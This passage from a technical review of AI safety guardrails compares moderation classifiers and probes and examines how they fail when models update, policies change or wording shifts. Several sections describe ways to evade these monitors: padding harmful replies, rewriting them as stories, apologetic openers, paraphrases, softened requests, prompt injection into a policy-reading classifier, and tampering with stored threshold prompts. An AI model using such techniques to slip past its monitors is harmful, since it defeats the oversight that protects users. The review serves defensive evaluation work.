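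The design may also make it easier to cover a new type of harm, because the developer can train one more specialist and update the router without changing the existing specialists. When Mo and colleagues added the five groups one at a time, RouteGuard kept its accuracy on earlier categories better than single models fine-tuned on each group in turn. However, they updated the router using a sample of 20% of the data from all the groups, whereas they trained the single models only on the new group. Giving the single models some of the old examples might have closed much of the gap.

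### Specialised products against general models

If narrow training makes a guardrail brittle, an operator might do better with a general language model not specially trained in moderation. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports a test of this idea by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The title refers to an argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. The benchmark, BELLS, tested prompts but not outputs. It had 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with known attack techniques.

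The researchers gave general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Half of the BELLS score came from avoiding false alarms on direct harmless prompts and half from catching harmful prompts, both direct and disguised. In tests from January and February 2025, the general models outperformed the specialised products. Two products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct harmful requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including weapons of mass destruction. Specialised products also tended to flag anything written in the style of an attack, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

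The comparison was partly unfair, since LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect attack techniques, not harmful subjects. The CeSIA team replies in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that a deployed filter has to handle both. Llama Guard is a better comparison because it is meant to detect harmful content. The team tested a 12-billion-parameter version on direct prompts only, and it did worse than every general model.

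That result no longer holds for the best specialised guardrails. BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, covers 33 systems and has separate tests for prompts and for exchanges. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate:

| System | Type | Prompts | Exchanges | Delay on exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | specialised | 94.9% / 0.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% | 0.13 s |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | specialised | 92.9% / 0.3% | 94.3% / 0.3% | 0.37 s |
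| Llama Guard 4 12B | specialised | 70.4% / 2.0% | 82.3% / 2.7% | 0.32 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | policy-reading | 89.0% / 0.0% | 90.2% / 0.0% | 0.52 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 93.5% / 0.3% | 94.6% / 0.2% | 0.76 s |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 89.5% / 0.3% | 95.4% / 0.0% | 1.12 s |
| Ministral 3B | general | 92.9% / 1.7% | 96.1% / 6.9% | 0.44 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general | 64.6% / 0.0% | 92.1% / 0.0% | 0.66 s |

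Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference in recall on exchanges between the leading specialised and general systems, and the typical specialised system was about five times faster. Specialised systems vary widely, though, and ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18% of harmful exchanges. Prompt results also can't substitute for output results. In the table, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about two thirds of harmful prompts but more than nine tenths of harmful exchanges.

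The exchanges were probably easier to classify than real ones. A model without safety training wrote all the replies, and a second model paraphrased them, removing caveats that had softened some of the harmful content. One author then checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs. High recall on such explicit material is weak evidence that a classifier will catch harmful replies that are careful and polite.

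General models kept an advantage on disguised prompts. Half of the specialised detectors wrongly flagged more than 50% of harmless requests written in the style of an attack, compared with a median of 14% for general models. But the specialised detectors in that part of BELLS-O were five products built to spot attacks. Waibl and colleagues didn't run Qwen3Guard or the other content classifiers on it, so they haven't tested whether the old finding in favour of general models still holds against those classifiers.

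Artificial Analysis partnered with Nvidia on a separate comparison that includes several Nvidia guardrails, though it says it conducted the analysis independently. The comparison ranks models by average F1 on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Each dataset has equal weight, so the 450 hand-written prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 real messages from ToxicChat. All three datasets date from 2023 or 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train on them. The comparison doesn't test guardrails on chatbots' replies.

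### Classifiers that read a written policy

A more ambitious proposal is to replace fixed classifiers with general models that read the operator's written policy. The operator of the gaming forum in the earlier example could then ban talk of cheating just by adding a sentence to the policy.

Domain adaptation theory shows why this could work. For a fixed classifier, the ban kept λ, the lowest combined error on old and new data, at 0.2 or more. When the input includes the policy, a post about cheating paired with the old rules is a different input from the same post paired with the new rules, so a single classifier can label both correctly and λ can fall to zero. The policy can also supply facts that the text lacks, such as whether the people asking about medicine doses are pharmacists or teenagers.

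This works only if the model applies the written policy rather than the notion of harm it learned in training. *Llama Guard* accepted custom categories in 2023, but it is harder for a model to apply a rule correctly than to take it as input. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 543 conversations in which a chatbot either follows or breaks its operator's rules. Typical rules forbid discounts or allow returns only for recent orders. The median policy had ten rules and the longest had 91. The test is closer to output checking than most benchmarks because it covers the chatbot's behaviour across a conversation.

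| Model | F1 on custom policies | Average F1 on six safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B without written reasoning | 72.5% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0% | 81.5% |
| WildGuard | 20.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner and WildGuard were about as good as DynaGuard on ordinary safety tests but nearly useless on custom rules. This suggests that recognising familiar harms and following a policy are separate skills. Hoover and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data. Ordinary safety examples raised its F1 on custom policies from 26.7% to only 33.3%, while examples covering thousands of policies raised it to 75.4%. The same team made the training and test sets, though the two sets share no rules, and many of the rules concern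 business conduct rather than danger. The result is good evidence that training can teach a model to follow unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence that the model can apply a subtle new definition of self-harm.

The best F1 in that test was 73%, which still leaves many errors. The general model Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. Because general models do best with one rule at a time, Hoover and colleagues labelled their training data by having GPT-4o judge each conversation against each rule separately and then combining the answers.

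OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, its policy-reading models, point to the same difficulty. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a model receives several policies at once and gets credit only if its verdict is right on all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general model GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 32.5% for the untuned model from which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard. The measure is strict, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time. But it reflects the task of an operator who has to enforce several policies at once.

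On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, tuning raised the larger model's F1 only from 80.4% to 82.9%. Tuning helped the smaller model more on BELLS-O, raising its recall on harmful exchanges from 78.8% to 90.2%, but the larger model reached 94.6% without tuning.

Giving a general model more policy text can make it less accurate. Waibl and colleagues compared a one-line request for a verdict with a longer instruction that listed the benchmark's 11 categories of harm. With the longer instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy on prompts fell from 93.9% to 89.8%, and two of the other three models also did slightly worse. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, from 74.5% to 84.5%. The researchers suspect that long instructions lead some models to invent exceptions, but they didn't test this. An operator who edits a policy should therefore retest old cases as well as new ones, since a new sentence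 about cheating could change verdicts on violence.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the same image is acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. Existing models often recognised the risky content but did not reliably change their verdicts when the rules changed. This result doesn't show how often text classifiers fail in the same way, but operators could usefully copy the test by running the same replies under the old and new policies and checking that only the intended verdicts change. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests text guardrails by requiring them to name every rule that a case violates, which makes it harder to reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

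Policy-reading models are also slower and more expensive. At BELLS-O's measured prices, checking a million exchanges would cost about $950 with GPT-5.2 and $100 with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Qwen3Guard-8B would cost $86 handling them one at a time, or $11 in batches. Judging each rule separately multiplies the work. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes applying the policy of the social network Bluesky to users' posts by running one small safety model ten times per post, once for each type of harm, with the full policy included every time.

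OpenAI runs its internal policy-reading model less often by using small, fast classifiers to select the content it assesses. Harmful content that the small classifiers miss never reaches the better model, so those errors remain. In some cases OpenAI also runs the slower model in the background while the user continues. This avoids the delay, but a harmful reply may reach the user before the model has finished assessing it.

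A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard say "access granted" against its operator's orders. The smaller version obeyed the operator 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its untuned counterpart. The test used chat, which the model isn't intended for, rather than classification. Still, the result is a reason to test such classifiers on replies that contain fake verdicts or fake policy changes.

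OpenAI recommends policy-reading models when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier and can tolerate delay. In the first weeks after a policy changes, an operator in this position could use one to enforce the new rule immediately, have people check a sample of its verdicts, and train a faster classifier once there are enough labels. The evidence does not support replacing every fixed classifier. Where the definition of harm is stable, Qwen3Guard caught more harm in BELLS-O than gpt-oss-safeguard did, in a quarter of the time. Being able to edit the policy may also not help when the wording of replies changes but the definition of harm does not.

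### Labels and base rates in benchmarks

A benchmark measures agreement with its own labels, which follow the policy of the people who made it. Training on GuardZoo's labels raised Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 from 80.2% to 91.3% on samples from the seven familiar sources. Some of the improvement probably came from learning GuardZoo's definition of harm, in which case some of the earlier "errors" were disagreements about policy. A deployer with a different policy might have preferred the original verdicts.

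The problem is worse for classifiers that read a policy. Artificial Analysis wrote one policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it unchanged on three datasets, each with its own annotators. The policy says that a romance scene between consenting adults is safe. If a dataset's annotators labelled such a scene toxic, a model that followed the policy would be marked wrong. BELLS-O avoids many of these disputes by leaving out borderline cases, but company policies are most likely to differ on those cases. Its replies also all come from one model, and a guardrail's calibration can vary with the model that wrote the response, as the next section describes.

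Harmful items are also far more common in benchmarks than in real use. They make up 65% of Young's prompts, 51% of GuardZoo and 77% of the BELLS-O exchanges. At BELLS-O's 77%, 98% of Ministral 3B's flags are correct. If only one reply in 1,000 were harmful, 1.4% of its flags would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

Like XSTest, BELLS-O is too small to measure a very low false-positive rate. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on BELLS-O's 300 harmless exchanges, but Waibl and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 1.3%, enough to make most flags false when harm is rare. By the same method, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,800 harmless examples with no false alarms.

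## Experiments that change the model behind the text

When an operator replaces the main model, a text classifier starts receiving replies from a different model. A probe has a further problem, because its inputs are the main model's activations, which change even if the text stays the same. Researchers have studied both effects by changing the model and keeping the guardrail fixed.

### One guardrail, ten writers

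Liu and colleagues ran nine guard models on replies by ten chatbots. The replies came from an existing set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training. The team computed each verdict's confidence with the rescaling formula given earlier, sorted the verdicts into 15 bins and calculated the calibration error separately for each chatbot. These are the extremes for four of the guard models:

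| Guard model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Lowest calibration error | Highest calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 31.2% (Llama 2) | 89.3% (Zephyr) | 22.2% (Solar) | 40.8% (Llama 2) |
| MD-Judge | 55.6% (Llama 2) | 92.6% (Zephyr) | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |
| WildGuard | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 94.5% (Zephyr) | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |

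Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 replies, so chance accounts for some of the variation. On 50 replies, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a calibration error of about 12% if its confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, or about 3% if its confidence were always above 90%. Most guard models have confidence above 90%, so the variation in WildGuard's error, from 9% to 37%, is probably not just chance.

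The differences in F1 are harder to interpret. Eight of the nine guard models had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's replies, but this may be because Llama 2 wrote fewer harmful replies, which lowers F1. The team also divided up an existing collection instead of having all ten chatbots answer the same prompts.

Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models generalise better if their training data come from many chatbots. WildGuard and two HarmBench classifiers were trained on such data, and their calibration errors averaged 19% to 20% across the ten chatbots. The Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard models, trained on data from a narrower range of sources, averaged 25% to 32%. However, HarmBench's developers had used the same replies as a validation set when fine-tuning their classifiers, which gives the two HarmBench classifiers an advantage.

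Recalibration tries to correct a classifier's confidence without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw values by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If the value for "unsafe" is 4 higher than the value for "safe", the "unsafe" score is 98%, and setting T = 2 lowers it to 88%. Liu and colleagues chose T using XSTest and applied it to every other dataset. They also tried contextual calibration, which measures how strongly a guard model favours one label on a blank input, and batch calibration, which estimates this bias from a batch of unlabelled examples.

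None of these methods helped much with responses. The average calibration error across the nine guard models and four response tests was 21.3% before recalibration, 19.8% with temperature scaling, 21.4% with batch calibration and 26.4% with contextual calibration. On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the error for five of the six models tested but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

A temperature T fitted to labelled replies from the chatbot in use might work better, but an operator seldom has those labels just after an update. Temperature scaling also doesn't change how verdicts rank by confidence, so an operator who sends the least confident 5% to human reviewers would send the same items as before.

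### Why a new model can break an old probe

The simplest classifier built on embeddings is logistic regression, which bases its score on a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The weights fit one model's coordinates, and ordinary training doesn't keep those coordinates the same when the model is updated. If an update swapped two coordinates, the embedding would contain the same information, but the old weights would multiply the wrong numbers.

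An update can make a classifier less accurate by mixing up the ranking of harmful and harmless texts, which lowers ROC-AUC. It can also move all the scores by a similar amount, which leaves ROC-AUC unchanged but puts the threshold in the wrong place. For example, if the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, an update that raises every score by one standard deviation increases that share to 9%.

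### Simulated drift

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that embedding drift severely damaged a classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above non-toxic ones. They converted 10,000 human-written comments from news sites, half of them toxic, to embeddings with two models from the Qwen family. They scaled each embedding to length 1, trained a logistic regression classifier, and then added artificial drift to the test embeddings without changing the classifier. At a drift setting of 0.02, ROC-AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, the level of guessing. 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 80%. They conclude that operators must retrain such classifiers with every model update.

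The drift was much larger than they describe. They equate a setting of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, which is correct if the whole drift vector has length 0.02. But the formula for random noise in their appendix adds a separate random number, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to each of 896 coordinates. The length of the noise is then

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

An embedding of length 1 with 896 coordinates has a typical coordinate of 0.033, so the noise is more than half as large as the numbers it is added to. In that many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle between the original and noisy embeddings is about arctan(0.60), or 31°.

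Another version of the drift adds the same vector, of length 0.02, to every embedding. This rotates each embedding by about 1° at most and moves every score by almost the same amount, so ROC-AUC should barely change. Sahoo and colleagues report that ROC-AUC fell to around 0.50 with this version too, at the largest settings. Their formula doesn't explain that result, which suggests that the experiment didn't follow the formula.

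The appendix also contains a derivation of the point of failure from the signal-to-noise ratio, given as 2.8 for a typical comment. But bell-curve noise at that ratio would reverse only about 5% of verdicts, far too few to reduce the classifier to guessing.

The 72% figure adds little to the finding of a collapse. Once scores are unrelated to toxicity, a classifier is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so if it is usually confident, it will usually be confident in its errors too. The figure is still a good reason not to rely on average confidence as a warning sign.

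Sahoo and colleagues also claim that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes toxic and harmless comments about 20% harder to separate. But their untuned model had 0.6 billion parameters and their tuned one had 4 billion, so the difference could be due to model size. They acknowledge that real updates may cause different drift and that they don't know how large it would be. The experiment shows that large random noise ruins this kind of classifier, but not that updates produce it. The comments never changed, so the experiment also doesn't test what happens when the writer changes. A later experiment, in which a machine rewrote human posts, does test this.

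### Real updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse, then modified the models and ran the original probes on them. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered ROC-AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on, lowered it by that much in 43% of tests and left it below 0.70 in 14%.

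The damage also depended on the probe's task. Across all the changes, 57% of privacy probe tests showed a large drop, compared with 8% of refusal probe tests. When Duan trained new probes on some of the modified models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost ROC-AUC. The activations still contained the information, but in a different direction from the one the old probe used.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests the situation closest to an operator's. Shire and Kim trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed across 16 publicly released model updates. Including tests with prompts from a second dataset, they made 18 comparisons. ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons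 and fell by more than half in one.

Many of these updates turned a raw model into a chatbot, which is a bigger change than most operators make. Four replaced one released chatbot with its successor:

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Recall before | Recall after | ROC-AUC before | ROC-AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
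| Llama 8B Instruct, 3 to 3.1 | 2.25 times | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct, 2 to 2.5 | 1.03 times | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi mini, 3 to 3.5 | 1.17 times | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |

The Mistral update halved recall, and an operator could easily mistake the resulting drop in flags for an improvement. False alarms increased most when Mistral's raw model became a chatbot. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. If 1% of prompts were harmful, precision would fall from 28% to 5%.

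These results show that an update does not always reduce a probe to guessing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) provides further evidence. In four model families, probes kept a similar ROC-AUC on later versions even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35°. Duan's larger losses may be partly due to probe design. Duan used activations from only the last token of each prompt and trained on at most about 600 examples, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and trained on 3,200.

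### Repairing a probe after an update

Shire and Kim tested a way to correct a misplaced threshold without new labels. The operator keeps a set of prompts already known to be harmless, runs them through the new model and resets the threshold so that the classifier again flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons from the first part of their study, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

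However, the stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaced ten with high-scoring harmful prompts could raise the threshold so much that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Duan's repair, called realignment, restores the ranking. It runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a mathematical map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activations. Realignment repaired all 111 damaged cases in Duan's test, although a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost ROC-AUC or raised ROC-AUC above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one form of realignment left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine comparisons from each part of their study. An operator who realigns a probe should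 therefore also reset its threshold.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce the need for repairs. Its probes use the similarity between a text's activations and those of a fixed set of reference texts, instead of the raw activations. They degraded less than ordinary probes after two Qwen models were quantised and fine-tuned.

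Most of this evidence concerns prompts. In a small check of 12 cases, Duan found that the probes' ROC-AUC fell by 0.082 on responses and by 0.030 on prompts. Shire and Kim used the same prompts before and after each update, but for a probe that checks outputs, both the activations and the replies would change.

### Safety signals that come from the prompt

A classifier can appear to classify replies while relying mostly on the prompt. Harmful requests get harmful replies more often than harmless requests do, so the prompt alone often predicts the label. The problem may stay hidden until the main model changes. If a new model refuses requests that the old one answered, the classifier may flag the refusals as harmful.

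Kadadekar (2026) measured this effect in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, using general-purpose embeddings from four models and two datasets of human-labelled replies, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Classifiers that received only the prompt predicted whether the reply was safe with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF. When Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts, the prompt-only scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where each pair of replies shares one prompt.

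The replies contained some information about safety. In the matched comparison, logistic regression on their embeddings reached 0.63 to 0.70 on BeaverTails and 0.73 to 0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Simple stylistic features such as length and punctuation reached 0.56 and 0.64, respectively, so part of this signal may have little to do with harm.

Kadadekar also tested a shortcut that needs no harmful examples, which are scarce. It scores a reply by its similarity to the average safe reply. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.46 and 0.55, about as good as guessing. Safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt share a topic, so their averages point in nearly the same direction, and similarity to the safe average doesn't separate them.

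Using the difference between the safe and unsafe averages raised ROC-AUC to between 0.59 and 0.74. About 100 labelled unsafe replies on BeaverTails, and about 600 on PKU-SafeRLHF, were enough for most of this improvement. The method is still too weak to use as a filter. With the threshold set to accept about 5% of unsafe BeaverTails replies, it accepted fewer than 10% of safe ones.

A dedicated guard model's verdict on a reply can also depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' replies with a single space and asked Llama Guard models to judge the replies. Llama Guard 3 assigned "safe" an average probability of 63% when the prompt was safe and 16% when it was unsafe, though an empty reply is harmless in both cases. Empty replies are unusual input, so the size of the effect may differ in real conversations. An operator can run a more realistic test by pairing each harmful prompt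 with both a refusal and a harmful answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Reasoning traces

A new model may also write a kind of text that the guardrail has never checked. Reasoning models, for instance, write out a trace of intermediate steps before their final answer. In an example from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model refuses in its final answer, but its trace describes ways to conceal the mace. This matters if users can see the trace.

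Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on 5,000 sets of prompts, traces and final answers. Fourteen of the models did best on prompts, next best on final answers and worst on traces. WildGuard's F1 fell from 69.9% on final answers to 59.6% on traces, and Qwen3Guard-8B's fell from 83.6% to 75.7%. The share of unsafe items was almost the same for both kinds of text, so it doesn't explain the difference. The best model on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored less than two points lower on them than on final answers. But three language models supplied most of the labels, so the scores have the same weakness as GuardZoo's.

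In 2026, PAN, which organises shared tests of text analysis, ran a competition that tested safety classifiers on reasoning traces with human labels. According to PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026*, the traces were written by AI, divided into steps and presented with the user's query. The queries included harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless questions with alarming words. Entrants had to decide whether each trace was safe as a whole and which steps were unsafe.

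Condrey (2026), one of the entrants, reports in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* that a classifier based on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in testing. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe traces. Flipping a coin would have scored about 0.50 on the test set.

The test data differed from the training data in several ways. Condrey found that training traces had 40 to 56 steps on average and were all in one language, while test traces averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. PAN counted 15% of training traces as unsafe or potentially unsafe, compared with 44% in validation and 55% in testing. The result shows how misleading a validation score can be, but not which of these differences made this one misleading.

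Condrey argues that validation favoured features that were useless on the test data, and claims that XLM-RoBERTa, the model with the best validation score, did worst in testing. Condrey's results contradict the second claim, because two simpler systems scored lower than XLM-RoBERTa in both validation (0.502 and 0.624) and testing (0.362 and 0.350).

Condrey got better results by checking separately whether the query was harmful and whether the trace contained a refusal. A language model judged the query, and the system detected refusals using a list of refusal phrases in 22 languages. It labeled a trace unsafe only if the query was harmful and the trace contained no refusal. This scored 0.64, and adding more language model judgments raised the score to 0.66, third among seven entrants. But this rule checks the trace only for a refusal, so it would miss harmful content in a reply to an innocent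 query or in a trace that also contains a refusal.

The winning team scored 0.75 by combining several judgments from Granite Guardian with step-by-step verdicts from Qwen3Guard. Identifying the unsafe steps was much harder. The best score was 0.31 out of 1, too low for an operator to rely on the classifier to remove only the harmful part of a trace.

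## Experiments with evasive wording

Rewording a text can change a guardrail's verdict even if the main model and the guardrail stay the same. Harm depends on what a text would lead someone to do or believe, but classifiers learn from words. They can therefore miss dangerous instructions in a polite, neutral reply or flag a crime story whose threats endanger nobody. Zaratiana and colleagues traced many of GLiGuard's false alarms on prompts to words such as "charge" and "punish" that people had used figuratively or innocently.

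To separate the effect of wording from that of content, researchers rewrite a text, check that its meaning has survived and compare the verdicts.

### The same reply in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors on 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, from a public dataset with human labels. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful people judged the replies to be.

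| Detector | Harmful replies missed: original | As news | As a story | False alarms: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Bulleted lists changed the miss rates by no more than two percentage points, which is a single reply, since there were only 50 harmful replies. Stories raised WildGuard's misses from 1 to 6. They raised the HarmBench classifier's misses from 6 to 18, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

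The three detectors that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. So part of the problem is that stories get lower scores whether or not they are harmful, and a lower threshold for stories would catch some of the harmful ones that were missed. But the operator would first need to know which replies were stories. The HarmBench classifier's overall accuracy also fell, from 83% to 75%.

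Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate evasion. When they padded harmful replies with harmless text, WildGuard, the most accurate detector on the original replies, labeled all 50 harmful replies as safe. The HarmBench classifier missed at most 24% under the standard versions of this attack, but 94% when the padding was much longer. Adding a request for a "safe" verdict to the reply had almost no effect on any of the four detectors.

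Opening a harmful reply with an apology can also make it look safer, because chatbots often apologise when they refuse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* on 11 general language models, using 2,303 pairs of replies about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, each model compared a reply with a copy that began with an apology, and the correct answer was that the two were equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97 points out of 100 for the copy with the apology. Command R had a 49-point preference for the version without it, and Command R Plus had almost no preference.

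A guardrail scores one reply at a time, so these figures are not its error rates. If an apology lowered a reply's harm score from 0.91 to 0.90, the apologetic copy would be judged safer in every comparison, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test with replies from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's replies made a difference of up to 15 percentage points in how often a model judged that chatbot safer, and swapping the order of the replies made a difference of up to 29 points.

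Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the models that agreed best with human labels were not always the least sensitive to features such as apologies. If most safe replies in a test set open with an apology, a model can score well just by detecting apologies. A majority vote of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, reduced the effects of apologies and order but didn't remove them.

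In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often paraphrasing a reply reverses a guard model's verdict. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the replies that a model had confidently scored as unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it had confidently scored as safe.

The high figures probably exaggerate the problem. A set of paraphrases counts as a failure if any one of them reverses the verdict, so if each paraphrase had a 5% chance of doing so, 40% of sets of ten would fail. Three of the six rates for unsafe replies are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that some groups were very small. The small language model that wrote the paraphrases also checked them, and it may have accepted some that change the meaning. For example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent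 any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people in. In a clearer failure, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% chance of being safe, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 41%.

### Requests that leave their aim unstated

Wording also affects the main model, and can mislead it in the same direction as the guardrail. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) used 647 harmful requests, each in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Language models wrote the new versions, and human annotators checked a sample and confirmed that the intent was unchanged. The main model, Gemma-4-31B, had eight tries at each request and answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once.

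Karne set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts and then compared how many of the harmful requests it flagged:

| Detector | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, of those Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 76% | 59% | 55% |
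| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 22% |

The last column matters most to an operator, because a detector adds little by flagging a request that the main model would refuse anyway. The probes did no better than most of the text classifiers, even though they used Gemma's activations. When Karne softened a request, the signal of harm in those activations weakened, and Gemma became more likely to answer.

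Karne also tested whether bluntness itself was driving the verdicts. Karne measured the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of the same request, then added that change to the activations while Qwen3Guard processed indirect requests, without changing their text. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Using the change calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so most of the effect came from bluntness rather than harm.

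These results cover only prompts. Gemma refused 344 requests in the blunt version but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of those requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. An output or exchange classifier could still catch those answers, but Karne didn't test one.

Some detectors that need little compute rely on the main model's tendency to refuse. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely the model is to open its reply with agreement or with a refusal. This method would probably miss many of the softened requests, because those are the ones Gemma tended to answer.

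Kramár and colleagues found that prompts about cyberattacks were also harder to detect when written as stories. The probe they selected for further tests missed 9% of short, plainly worded attack requests and 42% of requests that a language model had worked into a narrative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 9% of the plain requests and 21% of the narrative ones. An automated check confirmed that the narrative versions still produced harmful replies.

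### Training on matched wordings

One remedy is to train the classifier to classify a text the same way however it is worded. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard model to bring its scores for a set of paraphrases closer to a single target. The target comes from the model's own scores, so the method needs no human labels. But if a model misclassifies every paraphrase in a set, this training will mostly make its errors more consistent rather than correct them.

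Using the average score as the target made verdicts more stable, but partly by pushing everything towards "safe", and accuracy on human-labelled replies fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore adjusted the target for the skew of the scores. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, for example, the target is near the scores of the less safe majority. With this method, the average rate of reversals fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian, and accuracy rose by about two points for both.

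The retraining carried over only partly to styles absent from training, including legal language and pirate talk. In tests on these styles, all six models reversed confidently unsafe verdicts less often than before retraining, but three reversed confidently safe verdicts more often. For the larger Granite Guardian, reversals of confidently safe verdicts rose from 19% to 27%.

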